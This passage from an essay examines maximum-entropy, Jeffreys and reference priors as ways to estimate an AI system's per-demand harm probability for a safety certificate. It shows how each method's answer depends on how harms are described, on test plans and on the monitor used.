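As M grows, (ln W)/M approaches the entropy of the observed frequencies. So the frequencies with the greatest entropy can arise in the most ways, and when M is large, even a small difference in entropy greatly changes the number of ways. For example, frequencies that rise in a straight line from face to face and also give an average of 4.5 have an entropy only 0.018 below the maximum. Yet over 1,000 rolls, the maximum-entropy frequencies can arise in roughly 70 million times as many ways.

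More ways means more probable only if every sequence is equally probable, which is the principle of indifference again, applied to sequences. Jaynes also limited the claim. The maximum-entropy frequencies are overwhelmingly probable, he wrote, if the analysis includes all the constraints that operate in the experiment, and nothing in the mathematics can show that it does. (Williamson defends spreading belief on other grounds, as a way to limit the worst expected loss.)

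Jaynes thought a failed prediction could be especially valuable because it can reveal a missing constraint. In his account, the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs had effectively maximized entropy when he worked out the statistical behaviour of matter, but by 1900 his results disagreed with measured heat capacities. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, and finding it led to quantum theory. Physicists could repeat their measurements and lose nothing by being wrong for a time, but a constraint missing from a harm certificate might not be noticed until the harm occurs.

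He added that the rule gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose distribution is sharply peaked. The huge number of microscopic states guarantees a sharp peak for the pressure of a gas. No comparable averaging applies to whether one AI system causes harm on one demand.

### The conflict with Bayes's rule

A Bayesian who adopts maximum entropy also wants to update by Bayes's rule, but Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971) that the two conflict. For example, suppose someone knows only that a die has six faces and is about to be told its long-run average. The laws of probability require her present credence in each face to equal the average of the credences she might have once told, weighted by how probable she finds each possible long-run average.

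If the announced average is 4.5, maximum entropy gives faces one and six a combined probability of 0.40, and faces three and four only 0.28. An announced average of 2.5 reverses the distribution and gives the same two totals. Because an exponential curve bends upwards, one and six are together more probable than three and four for every average except 3.5. Anyone who thinks another average is possible should therefore consider one and six more probable even before the announcement, but at that stage the rule gives each pair 1/3. A person can meet both requirements only by being certain that the average will be exactly 3.5, and someone who has never examined the die has no grounds for that certainty.

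Tribus and Motroni replied in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"* that the result demonstrates consistency with Bayes's rule. They pointed out that the background information alone already implies an expected value at the midpoint. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, rejected this defence and a second one, and maintained that the difficulty verges on inconsistency. Shimony (1973), in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, rejected a defence by the physicist Arthur Hobson. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Someone who thinks that the die may be loaded either way can expect an average of 3.5 as a best guess, but cannot consistently be certain of it.

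A more promising reply treats the constraint as a condition on the assessor's probabilities, not as an event that might or might not happen. The constraint then needs no prior probability, and Bayes's rule does not apply to it. The drawback is that most evidence does come from events, such as someone rolling the die and writing down the results.

Teddy Seidenfeld, a philosopher and statistician, had emphasized the conflict in *Why I Am Not an Objective Bayesian* (1979), and in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) he showed when it arises. Maximum entropy and Bayes's rule agree if the prior is uniform and the new information only rules some cases in or out. For example, both give each even face a probability of 1/3 once a die roll is known to be even. Under more general constraints, they no longer always agree. Seidenfeld showed that in Jaynes's die problem, read as Jaynes intended, no prior that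 ignores the order of the rolls leads a Bayesian to the maximum-entropy predictions.

Bayesian and maximum-entropy answers to the die problem can differ a lot or a little, depending on the prior. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, found that his Bayesian solutions departed radically from the maximum-entropy one and were much more probable. But a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all possible sets of six face probabilities, and then learns that the long-run average is 4.5, gives face six a probability of 0.342, while maximum entropy gives 0.347.

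In the running case, the disagreement is much larger. Jaynes's examples use an average over many past instances as the constraint. If an assessor does this with the harm record, the average number of harms per demand is zero, and the only distribution with that average is the one in which harm is impossible. Ten harmless demands would give the same result as 10,000. A defender of maximum entropy would rightly say that the observed average is too imprecise to use as a constraint here. The assessor must then use Bayes's rule to take the record into account, which requires a prior that doesn't come from the record.

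### One in a million from twenty conditions

Suppose there is no record. With two cases, harm and no harm, entropy is greatest when each has a probability of 1/2.

A second assessor describes the same event in more detail. In this description, a system that pays invoices causes harm only if 20 yes-or-no conditions all hold. For example, an invoice must be fraudulent, the system must fail to notice, the human reviewer must be in a hurry, and the bank must raise no query. The conditions can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. Entropy is greatest when all these combinations are equally probable, and harm occurs in only one of them. The probability of harm is therefore about 0.95 in a million, just within the certificate's limit.

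A third assessor lists 20 faults, any one of which is enough to cause harm. There are as many combinations as before, but now the system is harmless in only one of them.

| How the assessor describes harm | Number of cases | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm or no harm | 2 | 0.5 |
| All of 19 conditions hold | 524,288 | 1.9 in a million |
| All of 20 conditions hold | 1,048,576 | 0.95 in a million |
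| At least one of 20 faults occurs | 1,048,576 | 0.999999 |

Nobody has tested the system in any row of this table. The number at the certificate's limit comes from the description alone, so a developer with 19 conditions can pass by splitting one of them in two.

When an assessor splits a case of probability p in half, the total entropy rises by p ln 2, so the rule moves probability towards the cases that the description divides most finely. A constraint reduces this effect but does not remove it. If Jaynes's die still averages 4.5, but the assessor counts "six, landing on the left" and "six, landing on the right" as separate cases, the probability of a six rises from 0.35 to 0.42. Seidenfeld proved in 1986 that maximum entropy is sensitive to the choice of possibilities in this way even when every description satisfies all the empirical constraints. Only a constraint on the harm probability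 itself would make the table's rows agree, and an assessor who had that constraint would not need the rule.

Halpern and Koller's *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* gives the same kind of example with colours. If the only question is whether an object is colourful, maximum entropy gives 1/2. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and each colour is a separate yes-or-no question, the answer is 7/8. The paper also shows that a seemingly harmless choice of vocabulary can have the same effect. Suppose that half of all birds fly. With "bird" and "flies" as the basic terms, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird. With "bird" and "flying bird" it gives 2/3, because a flying bird must be a bird, which leaves only three possible combinations.

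Halpern and Koller prove that when the information consists of plain facts and not probabilities, any rule whose answers do not depend at all on how the problem is described behaves essentially like logical deduction. For a system with no record, such a rule could report only that the harm probability lies between 0 and 1. It could not even presume that two propositions are independent when nothing connects them. Their conclusion is still more favourable to maximum entropy than this result suggests. They think the choice of language carries a good deal of information, and they construct rules that are unaffected by a limited class of changes, such as replacing "colourful" with the three colours.

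That gives the second assessor a defence, since someone who can name 20 separate conditions for harm knows more about the system than someone who can't. Safety engineers also have reason to trust a design in which many things must go wrong together. But the list of conditions doesn't show how often each one holds, or whether they hold independently. Maximum entropy assigns each condition a probability of 1/2 and treats them all as independent. If one corrupted data feed made all 20 conditions hold together on one demand in a thousand, the harm probability would be at least a thousand times the limit, even if each condition still held exactly half the time overall.

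Jaynes reported that, in years of using the rule in physics and engineering, he had not met a discrete problem where it failed to give a useful and reasonable result. In much of that work, physical theory supplies the list of cases, such as the energy levels of an atom. No theory of AI systems singles out a list of ways to cause harm. A regulator could prescribe a list, as with the period of T years, but the harm probability would still depend on how finely the regulator divided the possibilities.

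### The base measure

Another defect of the descriptions in the table is that an assessor who uses them cannot learn from experience. Over a long series of demands, the rule makes every sequence of cases equally probable, so earlier outcomes don't change the probability of harm on the next demand. After 10,000 harmless demands, the first assessor's probability is still 1/2. The second assessor's is still 0.95 in a million, and would be even if all 10,000 demands had ended in harm. Jaynes regarded this independence as a merit, since an assessor who has no information about correlations should not assume any. But to learn from a record, the assessor has to assume that the demands share an unknown harm probability θ and put a distribution on θ.

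Since θ can take any value between 0 and 1, the sum in Shannon's formula has to become an integral. The obvious candidate, −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx, changes with the parameterization, like the uniform priors for the cube factory. Jaynes argued that this is the wrong formula. If one starts with separate points, as in Shannon's theorem, and lets them become ever more numerous, the result is

H = −∫ p(x) ln [p(x) / m(x)] dx

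The function m(x), called the base measure, describes how densely the points lie. A change of parameter alters p and m by the same factor, so the ratio and the entropy stay the same. When the assessor knows the average of some quantity f(x), the solution is

p(x) = m(x) e^(λf(x)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the total probability one.

Without any constraint, the exponential factor disappears and p(x) is proportional to m(x), so the base measure is already a prior for someone who knows nothing. An assessor has to choose it before applying the rule, and every result depends on it. Jaynes called this the shortcoming that had to be removed before maximum entropy could fully solve the problem of priors.

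*Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You Are Looking Through* (2013) treats the choice of measure as the choice of representation. If every measure is admissible, the maximum entropy rule generally gives no definite answer, and it becomes useful only when someone narrows the set of measures. In some problems, the mathematical relation between the constraint and the question makes it possible to narrow the set without favouring one representation, but nobody knows how to do this in general.

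Jaynes hoped to find the measure by symmetry, as he had in Bertrand's chord problem. He imagined a large population with conflicting beliefs about an unknown chance such as θ. Everyone then receives the same new evidence, which multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. If the population is in total confusion, he reasoned, the evidence will change individual beliefs but not their overall distribution. The only density with this property is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which gives infinite weight to values near 0 and near 1.

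Jaynes supported this measure with the example of a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar. After one small sample dissolves in water, the chemist concludes that all of the compound will, whereas a uniform prior gives only a 2/3 probability that the next sample will dissolve. The chemist's inference is sensible because samples of one compound resemble each other closely. The demands on an AI system may differ more, and one harmless response is weak evidence about the rest. Jaynes accepted that the right choice of prior depends on the prior information. He interpreted the uniform prior as the state of knowledge of someone who has seen one success and one failure, and recommended it when both results are known to be physically possible.

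In the running case, this measure fails in the same way as his prior for a harm rate. When no harm has been recorded, the posterior has infinite total weight, concentrated at θ = 0. The assessor must either accept that harm is practically impossible or choose another measure for reasons that the symmetry argument did not provide.

### Large losses

Some certificates would have to limit the size of a loss as well as its occurrence. Suppose x is the loss from an incident, measured in units that make the average 1, and only losses above 20 count as catastrophic.

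If the assessor knows that the average loss is 1 and uses a uniform base measure, the exponential form gives a density of e^(−x). The probability of a loss above 20 is then e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion.

Another assessor records losses on a logarithmic scale, as seismologists record earthquakes, and knows that the average of ln(1 + x) is 1/2. The density is then proportional to e^(−λ ln(1+x)), which is a power of 1 + x, and the constraint makes it 2/(1 + x)³. This distribution also has an average loss of 1, but the probability of a loss above 20 is 1/21², or 1 in 441. Both assessors have followed the rule correctly, yet the second assessor's probability is about a million times higher than the first's.

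The base measure can also change the tail. If the first assessor keeps the same known average but uses a base measure uniform in ln(1 + x), the density becomes proportional to e^(−bx)/(1 + x), with b about 0.61.

| Known average | Base measure uniform in | Probability of a loss above 20 |
|---|---|---|
| x averages 1 | x | 2 in a billion |
| x averages 1 | ln(1 + x) | 0.45 in a million |
| ln(1 + x) averages 1/2 | x | 1 in 441 |

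A limit of one in a million would admit the system in the first two rows and reject it in the third.

A defender can reply that the assessors have different information, so different answers are proper. Jaynes made a similar point with two observers, one of whom knows an extra constraint. An assessor with a uniform base measure who knows both averages gets the power law, because it satisfies both constraints and has the greatest entropy of all distributions that satisfy the second. The exponential distribution implies that ln(1 + x) averages 0.60. An assessor who started with that distribution and then learned that the true average was 0.50 would have to raise the probability of catastrophe from 2 in a billion to 1 in 441. Assessors need about a hundred recorded losses to tell 0.50 from 0.60 with reasonable confidence, and a developer whose system has never caused harm has none.

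## Jeffreys priors and reference priors

Maximum entropy gives an assessor no usable base measure for θ when no harm has occurred. In 1946 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed deriving a prior from the statistical model, the formula that gives the probability of every possible set of data for each value of the unknown quantity. Bayes's rule requires a likelihood, so an assessor needs this formula anyway, and a prior derived from it seems to require no further opinion.

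### Fisher information

Jeffreys's rule uses Fisher information, which measures how well data can distinguish between neighbouring values of an unknown. For θ it is

I(θ) = average of (d ln p(x | θ) / dθ)²

where the average runs over the data x that a system with harm probability θ would produce. The derivative describes how much a small change in θ alters the probability of the data. If it is close to zero for most data, nearby values of θ predict almost the same results, and testing can hardly separate them.

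On a single demand, harm has probability θ and no harm has probability 1 − θ. The derivative is 1/θ after harm and −1/(1 − θ) after no harm, so

I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Fisher information from n independent demands is n times the information from one demand, which is 4 when θ is 0.5 and about 101 when θ is 0.01. Over 10,000 demands, the observed share of harms typically differs from θ by 0.005 when θ is 0.5 and by about 0.001 when θ is 0.01, so a small difference in θ is easier to detect near zero.

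The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. To see why it gives the same answer in every parameterization, suppose that a second assessor works with φ, which rises or falls smoothly with θ. By the chain rule,

d ln p / dφ = (d ln p / dθ) × (dθ/dφ)

Squaring and averaging gives I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², and therefore

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

This is the rule for changing variables that caused the trouble in the cube factory. Here it helps the assessors, because applying Jeffreys's rule to φ gives the same prior as applying it to θ and then converting. An assessor who thinks in probabilities and one who thinks in orders of magnitude will no longer disagree just because they use different scales.

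### The priors for a harm probability and a harm rate

For θ the rule gives the density

p(θ) = 1 / (π√(θ(1 − θ)))

The Jeffreys prior for θ, the probability of harm per demand, is Beta(1/2, 1/2), where Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). After h harms in n demands, the posterior is Beta(h + 1/2, n − h + 1/2), with mean (h + 1/2)/(n + 1). The prior therefore has the same effect as one extra demand counted as half harmful and half harmless.

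Casadei (2009, *Estimating the selection efficiency*) applies this prior to a particle physics problem with the same mathematics and notes that it is uniform on the scale (2/π) arcsin √θ. Jeffreys's rule is therefore still a kind of indifference, but the statistical model determines the scale, and equal steps on that scale are equally easy to detect. The prior credence that θ is below one in a million is 0.00064.

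The Jeffreys prior's density is highest at both ends of the range, so it gives the same credence, about 6.4%, to a harm probability above 99% as to one below 1%. Fang, Piegorsch and Barnes (2014), in *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis*, faced this problem in toxicology when estimating the probability of an adverse effect in unexposed animals. They call the high density near 1 problematic because such probabilities are usually small. They also concede that lowering it would draw on subjective knowledge, and they keep the Jeffreys prior as a last resort for when no historical data are available.

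Suppose the system causes harm at an average rate of λ times a year. The number of harms k in t years has a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the derivative of its log probability is (k − λt)/λ. Since k has variance λt, the Fisher information is λt/λ² = t/λ, and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2). The length of the test only multiplies the prior by a constant, which cancels when the assessor applies Bayes's rule.

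An assessor who measures time in hours instead of years uses the rate μ = λ/8,766. Converting the Jeffreys prior on λ to this rate gives a density proportional to μ^(−1/2), as does applying Jeffreys's rule directly to μ. An assessor could also start from the chance of getting through T years without harm. A uniform prior on that chance acted like T years of imaginary safe operation, but Jeffreys's rule gives the same prior on λ for every T.

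Any power of λ keeps its form when the time unit changes, so independence of the time unit does not by itself produce the power −1/2. That power comes from the Fisher information, and it makes a practical difference. Both λ^(−1/2) and the 1/λ that Jaynes's symmetry argument recommends are improper priors, meaning that their total weight is infinite. But Bhattacharya, Clarke and Datta (2008), in *A Bayesian test for excess zeros in a zero-inflated power series distribution*, point out that the posterior from λ^(−1/2) has finite total weight after a finite number of observations. A harm-free test of any length t is enough, and gives a mean rate of 1/(2t), whereas the total weight of the posterior from 1/λ stays infinite until the first harm.

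### Reference priors

In 1979 the Spanish statistician José-Miguel Bernardo reached the same priors by a different route. He looked for the prior under which an assessor should expect to learn the most from the data. The gain from data x is the divergence of the posterior from the prior,

D(x) = ∫ p(θ | x) ln [p(θ | x) / p(θ)] dθ

and the expected gain is the average of D(x) over all possible data, weighted by their probability under the prior. It is zero for someone who is already certain of θ, since no data can change that person's mind.

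The prior that maximizes the expected information gain from one demand puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1, because a single demand would then settle the question. To avoid this strange result, Bernardo imagined k repetitions of the whole experiment and let k grow. Unlimited repetitions would reveal θ exactly, so the expected gain from them represents everything the assessor does not yet know. Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2010) explain in *Reference priors for high energy physics* that this "missing information" is usually infinite. Statisticians therefore find the best prior for each k and take the limit of those priors, which they call the reference prior.

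Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, give a formula for this limit. Start with almost any prior, calculate its posterior density at θ after k repetitions, average the logarithm of that density over the data that θ would produce, and take the exponential. For large k the posterior is usually close to a normal curve with variance 1/(k I(θ)). The average logarithm of its height at the true value is then

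½ ln (k I(θ) / 2π) − ½

and the exponential of this is a constant times √I(θ), which is the Jeffreys prior. The formula also covers models in which the posterior does not approach a normal curve and Jeffreys's rule fails. For a single unknown the reference prior is unique and independent of the parameterization.

### Agreement with long-run frequencies

Both priors can also be justified without appealing to belief. Suppose someone repeats a test many times on a system with a fixed θ, each time calculating an upper limit on θ with 95% posterior probability. The limit's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it lies above θ. A prior is *probability matching* if coverage agrees with posterior probability, at least approximately in large samples. Casadei reports that reference priors reach this agreement faster than any other prior as the sample grows.

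This brings an objective prior closer to the frequencies that the public cares about, but the approximation is poor when the expected number of harms is small, which is the case that matters for the certificate. If θ is 2 in 10,000, a test of 10,000 demands ends without harm 13.5% of the time. The 95% upper limit from such a test is about 1.9 in 10,000, which is below θ, so the coverage is 86%. If θ is one in a million, the limit is above θ in every test, and the coverage is 100%. Exact agreement at every θ is impossible because harms come in whole numbers.

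Coverage also concerns repeated tests of one system. We cannot infer from it what share of the systems that pass certification are below the limit, because that share depends on which systems developers submit.

### When testing stops

Jeffreys's rule averages over data that the test could have produced, so the prior depends on the test plan. *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* (Sun and Berger, 2008) shows that the Fisher information in a test with a stopping rule is the information in one demand multiplied by the average number of demands before testing stops.

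Suppose a system causes its first harm on demand 10,000. One tester had planned to run exactly 10,000 demands, and another had planned to stop at the first harm. Under the second plan, the average number of demands is 1/θ, so the Fisher information is 1/(θ²(1 − θ)), and its square root is 1/(θ√(1 − θ)).

| Test plan | Jeffreys prior proportional to | Mean harm probability | Credence that θ is below 1 in 10,000 |
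|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10,000 demands | θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2) | 1.5 in 10,000 | 0.43 |
| Until the first harm | θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2) | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.63 |

Both testers saw 9,999 harmless demands followed by a harmful one, and the likelihood of that sequence is θ(1 − θ)^9,999 under either plan. Yet they disagree about whether θ is more likely to be above or below 1 in 10,000.

The dependence on the tester's stopping plan remains even when no harm occurs. Suppose two testers each set a maximum of 10,000 demands and see no harm. One would have stopped at the first harm, and the other would have continued. The mean harm probability is 0.42 in 10,000 for the first tester and 0.50 in 10,000 for the second, although both observed the same 10,000 harmless demands. If a tester had planned to continue until the first harm with no maximum, the prior for that plan would give no usable posterior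 after 10,000 harmless demands.

Many statisticians accept the *likelihood principle*, which holds that everything we can learn about an unknown from an experiment is in the likelihood of the data that actually occurred, so these stopping rules should make no difference. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the idea about stopping rules to the British statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. A subjective Bayesian follows the likelihood principle automatically by using the same prior for both test plans. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) objects that objective priors make the result depend on how someone collected the data, and therefore on intentions that a reader may not know.

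Traditional significance tests also depend on the stopping rule. In a drug trial described by *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020), the results are significant at the 5% level under one stopping rule (p = 0.014) but not under another (p = 0.0566). Bayesians have often cited such cases as a reason to prefer their own method, so it is embarrassing for them when their prior depends on the stopping rule too.

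Demortier and colleagues, who defend reference priors, reply that the likelihood principle applies once the data are in, whereas a reference prior belongs to the design stage. They say its purpose is to approximate a consensus of opinions for scientific communication, and that in large samples the likelihood outweighs the prior. For small samples, they advise treating the results as preliminary and checking how much they change with the prior.

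Anyone who wants probability matching, where posterior probabilities agree with long-run frequencies, has a further reason to let the prior depend on the stopping rule. Coverage is a property of the whole testing procedure, including when it stops, and Sun and Berger find that the matching prior changes with the stopping rule.

These replies show that the practice is reasonable for a laboratory that wants a standard way to report results, but not that the evidence requires the prior. Two assessors who know the same things about a system can get different priors because they intend to test it differently, and their intentions are not evidence about its safety. For a certificate, a regulator could require developers to register the test plan before testing. That would prevent a developer from choosing the more favourable plan afterwards, but the prior would still depend on somebody's choice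 of plan.

### Attempts and safeguards

Jeffreys's rule is much less appealing when a model has more than one unknown, as most statistical models do. Suppose a system causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and a safeguard then fails. Let a be the probability of an attempt on one demand, and f the probability that the safeguard fails when there is an attempt. The harm probability is then θ = a × f.

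Berger, Bernardo and Sun discuss a statistical model with this structure in *Overall Objective Priors* (2015). When either stage is the quantity of interest, the reference prior gives a and f independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) distributions, and the three recommend this prior as the general one for the model. Both a and f then have a mean of 1/2, so their product, the harm probability θ, has a mean of 1/4. An assessor who ignores the stages and applies Jeffreys's rule directly to θ gets a mean of 1/2.

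Jeffreys's rule for several unknowns gives a third answer. It uses the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix as the prior. In this model the information about the safeguard is proportional to a, because only attempts test it. This adds a factor of √a, which changes the prior for a to Beta(1, 1/2), with a mean of 2/3. The mean harm probability becomes 1/3.

| How the assessor applies the rule | Mean harm probability before testing | Credence that θ is below one in a million |
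|---|---|---|
| To θ alone | 1/2 | 0.06% |
| To both stages jointly | 1/3 | 0.10% |
| To each stage separately | 1/4 | 0.38% |

The invariance proof covers replacing one quantity with another only when each determines the other. It does not cover this case because θ does not determine a and f.

With longer chains, the choice of prior can decide whether a system is certified. Berger and colleagues derive the reference prior for outcomes with a natural order, which gives every stage of such a chain an independent Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. If harm requires 20 stages, its prior mean is about one in a million, the same number that maximum entropy produced from 20 conditions. Unlike with maximum entropy over a list of cases, test results change the estimates under this prior, but only for the stages the tests reach. Suppose the first stage never occurs in 10,000 demands. Its mean probability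 is then 50 in a million, while every later stage, still untested, keeps its mean of 1/2. A seven-stage chain therefore has a mean harm probability of 0.78 in a million, which is within the limit.

An engineer may have good reasons to believe in independent layers of protection, and could test the later layers by deliberately triggering attempts. Without such tests, the reduction from 50 in a million to 0.78 in a million comes entirely from how the system is described.

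Reference analysis addresses this by requiring the assessor to name the quantity of interest before deriving the prior, and to rank the remaining unknowns by importance. This ordering is still routine, for example in *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data* (2026). If the assessor lists the possible outcomes of a demand and names the probability of one of them as the quantity of interest, its reference prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), whatever the order of the others. An assessor who names harm therefore gets the same prior however finely anyone divides the harmless outcomes. This is an advance on maximum entropy, where splitting a condition in two could turn a fail into a pass.

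The drawback is that the priors for different quantities of interest are inconsistent. If the assessor names the attempt probability instead, its mean is also 1/2, and the same is true of the safeguard's failure probability. No single person could consistently hold all three means. Harm can never be more probable than an attempt, so if both probabilities have a mean of 1/2, they must be equal with certainty. The safeguard would then always fail, which contradicts its own mean of 1/2. A regulator who certifies only the total harm probability can ignore this, but one who also sets a standard for the safeguard will be using contradictory priors.

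### The marginalization paradox

In 1973 the statisticians Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described a set of related conflicts known as marginalization paradoxes. Demortier and colleagues work through an example in which two measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. The quantity of interest is the ratio r = μ/σ. If μ is the average distance from a dangerous temperature, for instance, r is the safety margin in standard deviations.

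The first assessor has both measurements and uses the prior 1/σ, which is the reference prior when μ is of interest. She calculates the joint posterior for r and σ, and integrates over σ to get a posterior for r alone. It turns out to depend on the data only through one number,

t = √2 × (average of the measurements) / (their standard deviation)

The second assessor receives only t. The probability of each value of t depends on r and not on σ, so he can ignore σ and apply Bayes's rule with a prior on r. Since t contains everything the first assessor used, there ought to be some prior on r that leads him to her conclusion.

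No such prior exists. If t is 0, her posterior and his likelihood are both proportional to e^(−r²), so he needs a uniform prior on r to agree with her. For a positive t, her posterior is proportional to

e^(−r²/(1+t²)) × [1 + erf(tr/√(1+t²))]

where erf is the error function. For large r, his likelihood is greater than this by a factor proportional to r. A uniform prior therefore gives him a different posterior, and he cannot change his prior to suit each value of t.

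If the first assessor had used a prior with finite total weight, the two calculations would have agreed, because they would have been rearrangements of the same sum. An improper prior does not guarantee agreement. Demortier and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing a lack of information about μ from a lack of information about r, which again makes the prior depend on the question. When r is the quantity of interest, the reference prior becomes 1/(σ√(1 + r²/2)), and the two assessors can agree.

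Some improper priors fail even with a single unknown. In their 2009 paper, Berger, Bernardo and Sun discuss an example by Donald Fraser, Georges Monette and Kai Wang Ng. The positive integers are arranged as a family tree in which each number θ has two children, 2θ and 2θ + 1, and one parent, θ/2 rounded down (1 is its own parent). An experiment reports one of θ's three relatives, each with probability 1/3.

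Someone who sees the report x knows that θ is either the parent of x or one of its two children. A uniform prior makes these three possibilities equally probable, so the credence that θ is a child of x is 2/3. But x is the parent of θ only a third of the time, whatever θ is, so anyone who bets at odds set by the posterior probability will lose steadily. The prior 1/θ corrects this mismatch between credence and frequency.

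To exclude such cases, Berger and colleagues require a reference prior to be *permissible*. It must give a finite posterior for all possible data, and its results must be close, on average over the data, to those from a sequence of ordinary priors that cover larger and larger ranges. The idea is that the true range of an unknown is finite but hard to specify, so an improper prior is acceptable as an approximation to a very wide one.

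Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026), in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, prove that a permissible prior cannot produce the kind of systematic mismatch found in the family tree, though it can still produce a milder one. They also refute the 2009 paper's conjecture that a prior that meets the permissibility requirement with one sequence of ranges will meet it with all of them. Whether an improper prior is a good approximation can therefore depend on how the assessor cuts off the range.

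Formal rules can also differ in whether they give a usable answer. Ramos, Achire Quispe and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*, applied three rules to the same distribution. The Jeffreys and reference priors gave finite posteriors, while the maximal data information prior gave an infinite one. Berger, Bernardo and Sun warn in their 2015 paper that replacing an improper prior with a very wide proper one makes this problem worse, because the posterior then looks acceptable but depends on an arbitrary choice of width.

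### One prior for every question

An assessor often has to answer several questions for one certificate. Suppose the certificate covers three mutually exclusive kinds of harm, and the assessor derives a separate reference prior for each. All three priors have a mean of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 1.5. After 10,000 harmless demands, the probabilities add up to 150 in a million, while an assessor who treats harm as one category gets 50 in a million.

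Jeffreys's rule gives a single prior for a model with several unknowns, but Berger and colleagues know of no such model in which they would recommend using it. In one example, the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 categories and there are only three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half an observation to every category, or 500 in total. The two categories that contain all the data therefore get a combined probability of only 4/503, or 0.8%, and the other 99.2% goes to categories with no observations.

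The rule can also produce a prior that is too spread out. Suppose someone measures each of a large number of unknown quantities once, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. The Jeffreys prior is uniform and gives sensible results for each quantity. But the posterior for the average of their squares concentrates around a value that is too high by 2, and measuring more quantities does not correct the error. Many priors that look harmless individually can together amount to a strong opinion.

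Berger and colleagues consider three ways to find one prior for all purposes. If every unknown in the model has the same reference prior, the assessor can use that one. Otherwise the assessor can search a family of candidates for the prior whose posteriors are on average closest to the separate reference posteriors. In a hierarchical approach, the assessor treats the choice within such a family as another unknown and gives it a reference prior.

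In the example with 1,000 categories, the search leads to a prior that adds about 1/1,000 of an observation to each category. Category 240 then has a probability of about 0.5, category 876 about 0.25, and each of the others 1 in 4,000. These results are much more sensible for only three observations.

The same prior would be dangerous in a harm certificate. Suppose that only one of m categories is harmful and that a system handles 10,000 demands without harm. The mean harm probability is then (1/m)/10,001, which is 50 in a million with two categories and 0.1 in a million with 1,000. A developer could get just under the limit by splitting the harmless outcomes into 99 categories, for 100 in all. Berger and colleagues designed this prior for cases where every category is of interest. Their method lets an assessor give harm more weight than the other categories, but the result here would be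 the same because the search covers only priors that treat all categories alike. Including unequal priors in the search could bring back Beta(1/2, 1/2) for harm, but people could then dispute the choice of candidates.

Berger, Bernardo and Sun acknowledge in their paper that its results typically depend on the parameterization, the weights and the family of candidates. In *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), Mendoza and Gutiérrez-Peña object that the methods need too many arbitrary inputs, and call the paper more of a brainstorming than a general solution. In *Rejoinder to Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015), the three agree, and write that after years of work they had accepted that they would not find a general solution.

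Later work has not supplied an opinion-free prior either. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compares eight ways to assign prior probabilities to competing models and finds none that statisticians could recommend in general. *Inferential Models* (2026) accepts that formal priors often produce excellent results, but argues that this is no reason to treat them as objective knowledge.

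### The prior and the monitor

Jeffreys's rule gives a unique prior for a single unknown and a fixed test plan. It removes the dependence on the units and scale used to express θ, which made the principle of indifference fail. The assessor still has to choose the test plan, the quantity of interest, the ranking of the other unknowns and the list of outcomes, but these choices are now all part of the statistical model or of the question the assessor uses it to answer.

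The equipment used in a test belongs to the model too. Suppose that a monitor detects each harm with a known probability d. The probability of recording a harm on one demand is then dθ, and the Jeffreys prior for θ is proportional to

θ^(−1/2) (1 − dθ)^(−1/2)

Before testing, the mean harm probability is 1/2 with a perfect monitor and close to 1/3 with one that misses almost everything. Installing a worse monitor thus lowers the initial estimate of harm, although the system has not changed. A defender can reply that the prior is meant to give the data from a particular experiment as much influence as possible, not to describe the system. But then the posterior does not simply reflect the evidence about the system, and the reason to trust it has to be that the method performs well.

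The model's most important assumption may be that all demands are independent and share one value of θ. The Fisher information formula relies on this assumption. If a single hidden fault can affect thousands of demands in a row, or if users start to give the system harder tasks after certification, 10,000 demands contain less information about future harm than the formula implies. Jeffreys's rule cannot reveal the error because it derives the prior from the same model. A regulator can ask engineers to test the assumption, but has to rely on their judgement about which dependencies to look for.

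## Williamson's calibrated objective Bayesianism

Indifference, maximum entropy and Jeffreys's rule each supply a prior for Bayes's rule to combine with the record, but Jon Williamson's theory works without one. An assessor who follows it works out which chances her present evidence leaves open, then adopts the least committal credence that those chances allow. When new evidence arrives, she starts again from the beginning. *Objective Bayesianism* presents this as a theory of rational degrees of belief rather than of statistical inference, so its estimates of chances can come from ordinary statistics.

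Williamson's theory looks promising for a harm certificate because it turns a confidence bound into a credence. The bound needs no prior, but on its own it doesn't assign a probability to anything a regulator asks about.

### The three norms

Williamson states three norms:

- *Structural.* A person's credences should obey the laws of probability.
- *Evidential.* If she establishes from evidence that the true chances belong to some set of possible chance functions, her credences should lie in the convex hull of that set. (A chance function assigns a chance to every proposition.)
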